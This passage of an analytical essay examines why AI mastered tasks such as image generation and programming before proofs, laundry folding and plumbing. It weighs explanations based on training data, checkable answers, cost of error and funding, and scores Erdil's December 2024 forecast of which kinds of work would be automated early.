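Some tasks also turned out to need broad knowledge, as people had predicted. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good machine translation was impossible because it would take encyclopaedic knowledge. His example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. To translate it, you have to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needed such knowledge, and early programs failed for lack of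 it. But he was wrong to think that machines could never have it. Language models translate well partly because they have learned a great deal about the world.

### Where money and researchers go

Machines may also learn some tasks first simply because more people work on those tasks. Narayanan similarly argues that Moravec's paradox reflects what AI researchers choose to work on.

In 2019 OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, solved a Rubik's Cube, but the company later disbanded its robotics team. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who said that a shortage of data had held robotics back, while other fields were "very, very rich with data". *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that the company turned to generative AI after releasing GPT-3 and was hiring for a new robotics team by 2024.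 A leading AI laboratory therefore had no robotics team for about three years, while it was making rapid progress with language. That must have widened the gap between the two fields, though Zaremba's explanation suggests that the shortage of data led to the decision to disband the team.

If funding decided the order, AI would be able to program well before it could do plumbing. AI companies employ thousands of programmers, few of whom know plumbing. These programmers can judge the code it writes and are also customers for the product.

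Funding doesn't explain why AI could write good essays while companies were still struggling to build self-driving cars. By 2022 companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars, according to a widely quoted McKinsey estimate, or roughly a thousand times what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair, since the larger figure includes salaries, vehicles and many failed companies, but self-driving was still by far the more expensive project.

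### Three facts that need explaining

A fair way to compare the six explanations is to apply them to the same three facts. AI made pictures that people wanted before it solved open problems in mathematics. Driverless cars carried paying customers before robots could reliably fold household laundry. AI took on substantial programming tasks before any robot could do a plumber's work.

| Explanation | Pictures before research proofs | Driving before laundry | Programming before plumbing |
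|---|---|---|---|
| What evolution refined | Unclear | Unclear | Fits |
| Training data | Fits | Needs help | Fits |
| Checkable answers | Wrong way round | Wrong way round | Fits |
| Cost of error | Unclear | Wrong way round | Fits |
| Different routes | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Money and researchers | Unclear | Fits | Fits |

Five of the six explanations fit the last column, so comparing programming with plumbing is a poor way to tell which one is right. Unlike plumbing, programming is a recent skill with plenty of online examples, automatic tests and mistakes that are usually easy to undo, and it had eager investors.

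The availability of training data comes closest to explaining all three. Captioned pictures were far more plentiful than research proofs. But the internet held no more records of how people steer than of how they fold. Companies got their driving data by paying people to drive cars full of sensors, so the data explanation has to be combined with the one about money. It probably also has to be combined with Rivière and Denain's point about small errors of position.

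Money explains the timing of self-driving cars, but not why pictures came before proofs, because OpenAI was working on both at about the same time. In early 2022 it published a paper with six authors on a program that proved some competition problems in Lean, and one with five authors on DALL•E 2. The public was using DALL•E 2 within months, but AI took another four years to prove major open problems. During that time, developers learned to train language models on tasks whose answers can be checked.

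A combined account of the order is plausible and fits every case, but it is suspiciously easy to construct, because with six explanations to choose from, somebody could explain almost any order. In this account, machines could make pictures as soon as developers had enough examples, but proofs had to wait for training on checkable answers. Driving had funding and could tolerate small errors. If robots had folded laundry before cars drove themselves, people would have explained that order by saying that mistakes in folding laundry don't kill anyone.

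### Erdil's list after two years

A forecast made in advance is a better test, and Erdil published one on 27 December 2024.

Machines have since improved at two of the kinds of work he expected them to take on early. In art, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that American adults recognised AI pictures from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to guessing. In software, Karpathy found coding agents only "kind of helpful" until a turning point in December 2025, according to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

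| Work | Erdil's forecast | Already visible in December 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early | Silver-medal standard at the Olympiad | Proofs of major open problems |
| Software | Early | Assistants in wide use | Agents doing some large jobs with little supervision |
| Digital art | Early | Image generators in everyday use | Pictures that most people can't tell from human work |
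| Remote management | Early | Little | Not clearly automated |
| Car repair and plumbing | Late | No robot close | No robot close to the whole job |
| Surgery | Late | Surgeons steering robots by hand | Much the same |

Comparing each of the four early kinds of work with each of the three late ones gives 12 pairs. Erdil got the order right in nine. Nobody can score the other three yet, all of which involve management.

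That is an excellent record, but the third column of the table suggests that it wasn't a hard test. OpenAI had announced o3 one week before Erdil published his list. o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had managed about 2%, and fixed 72% of the checked SWE-bench problems. Someone with no theory who ranked these kinds of work by how well AI was already doing them would have got the same nine pairs right. Erdil's theory made a difference only for management, the one early item on which AI had shown little ability.

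Two of the explanations also lead to different predictions about management. Erdil expected early progress there because senior managers differ so much in ability. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index suggests the opposite for chief executives, whose results are hard to verify or simulate, and it gives executives the lowest average score of any seniority level. If AI becomes very good at running companies before it can process insurance claims reliably, that will be evidence for Erdil's explanation and against the one based on checkability. But Erdil hedged his prediction. He thought that law and custom would keep people in the top jobs and that data would be scarce, so he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them.

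### Predicting the method as well as the task

Karpathy's comparison of the 1980s with the present suggests why the order is so hard to forecast. When people wrote programs by hand, it mattered whether someone could specify the task. Once networks learned by imitating examples, the amount of data mattered, and once they learned by trial and error, checkable answers mattered more. So forecasters have to predict how people will build AI before they can predict the order in which its capabilities will arrive.

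In 2016, anyone could see that the internet was full of essays and programs but had almost no records of robots folding clothes. A forecaster who ranked tasks by available data would have put essays and simple Python programs before laundry, and would have been right where the experts in that year's survey were wrong. But there was little reason then to think that predicting the next word, on a large enough scale, would produce a competent essay. Ranking by data would also have put research mathematics late, because it leaves out the effect of training on checkable answers.

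The data gap in robotics may be misleading in the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) observed in August that advances in the largest models were not usually improving robots, because robot builders relied on smaller models and their own data. But it warned that a sufficiently capable general model might control robots directly or greatly improve how people train them. Trends in robot data would then underestimate how fast robots could improve. A month later, language models began to make much faster progress on robot benchmarks. If that continues, the number of years of recorded robot movements will have been a poor basis for forecasting progress in robotics.

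In *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, Susskind prefers not to draw lines between what machines can and can't do, and to assume instead that they will take over more and more tasks, gradually, relentlessly and unpredictably. This is hard to refute because it doesn't predict which tasks they will take over next. A government could reasonably plan on that basis, but it doesn't help a school-leaver choose between plumbing and accountancy.

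Shorter-term forecasts are more promising. Once a machine has done a task in a laboratory, forecasters no longer have to guess which method will work, and the harm that mistakes can do gives some idea of how long the task will take to reach everyday use. Language models went from GPT-3 to ChatGPT in about two and a half years, whereas driving took 25 years to get from Navlab 5's trip across America to a driverless service open to the public. By that reasoning, once robots can fold clothes and operate on patients equally well in the laboratory, the folding robots should reach ordinary customers years earlier, provided people can afford them.
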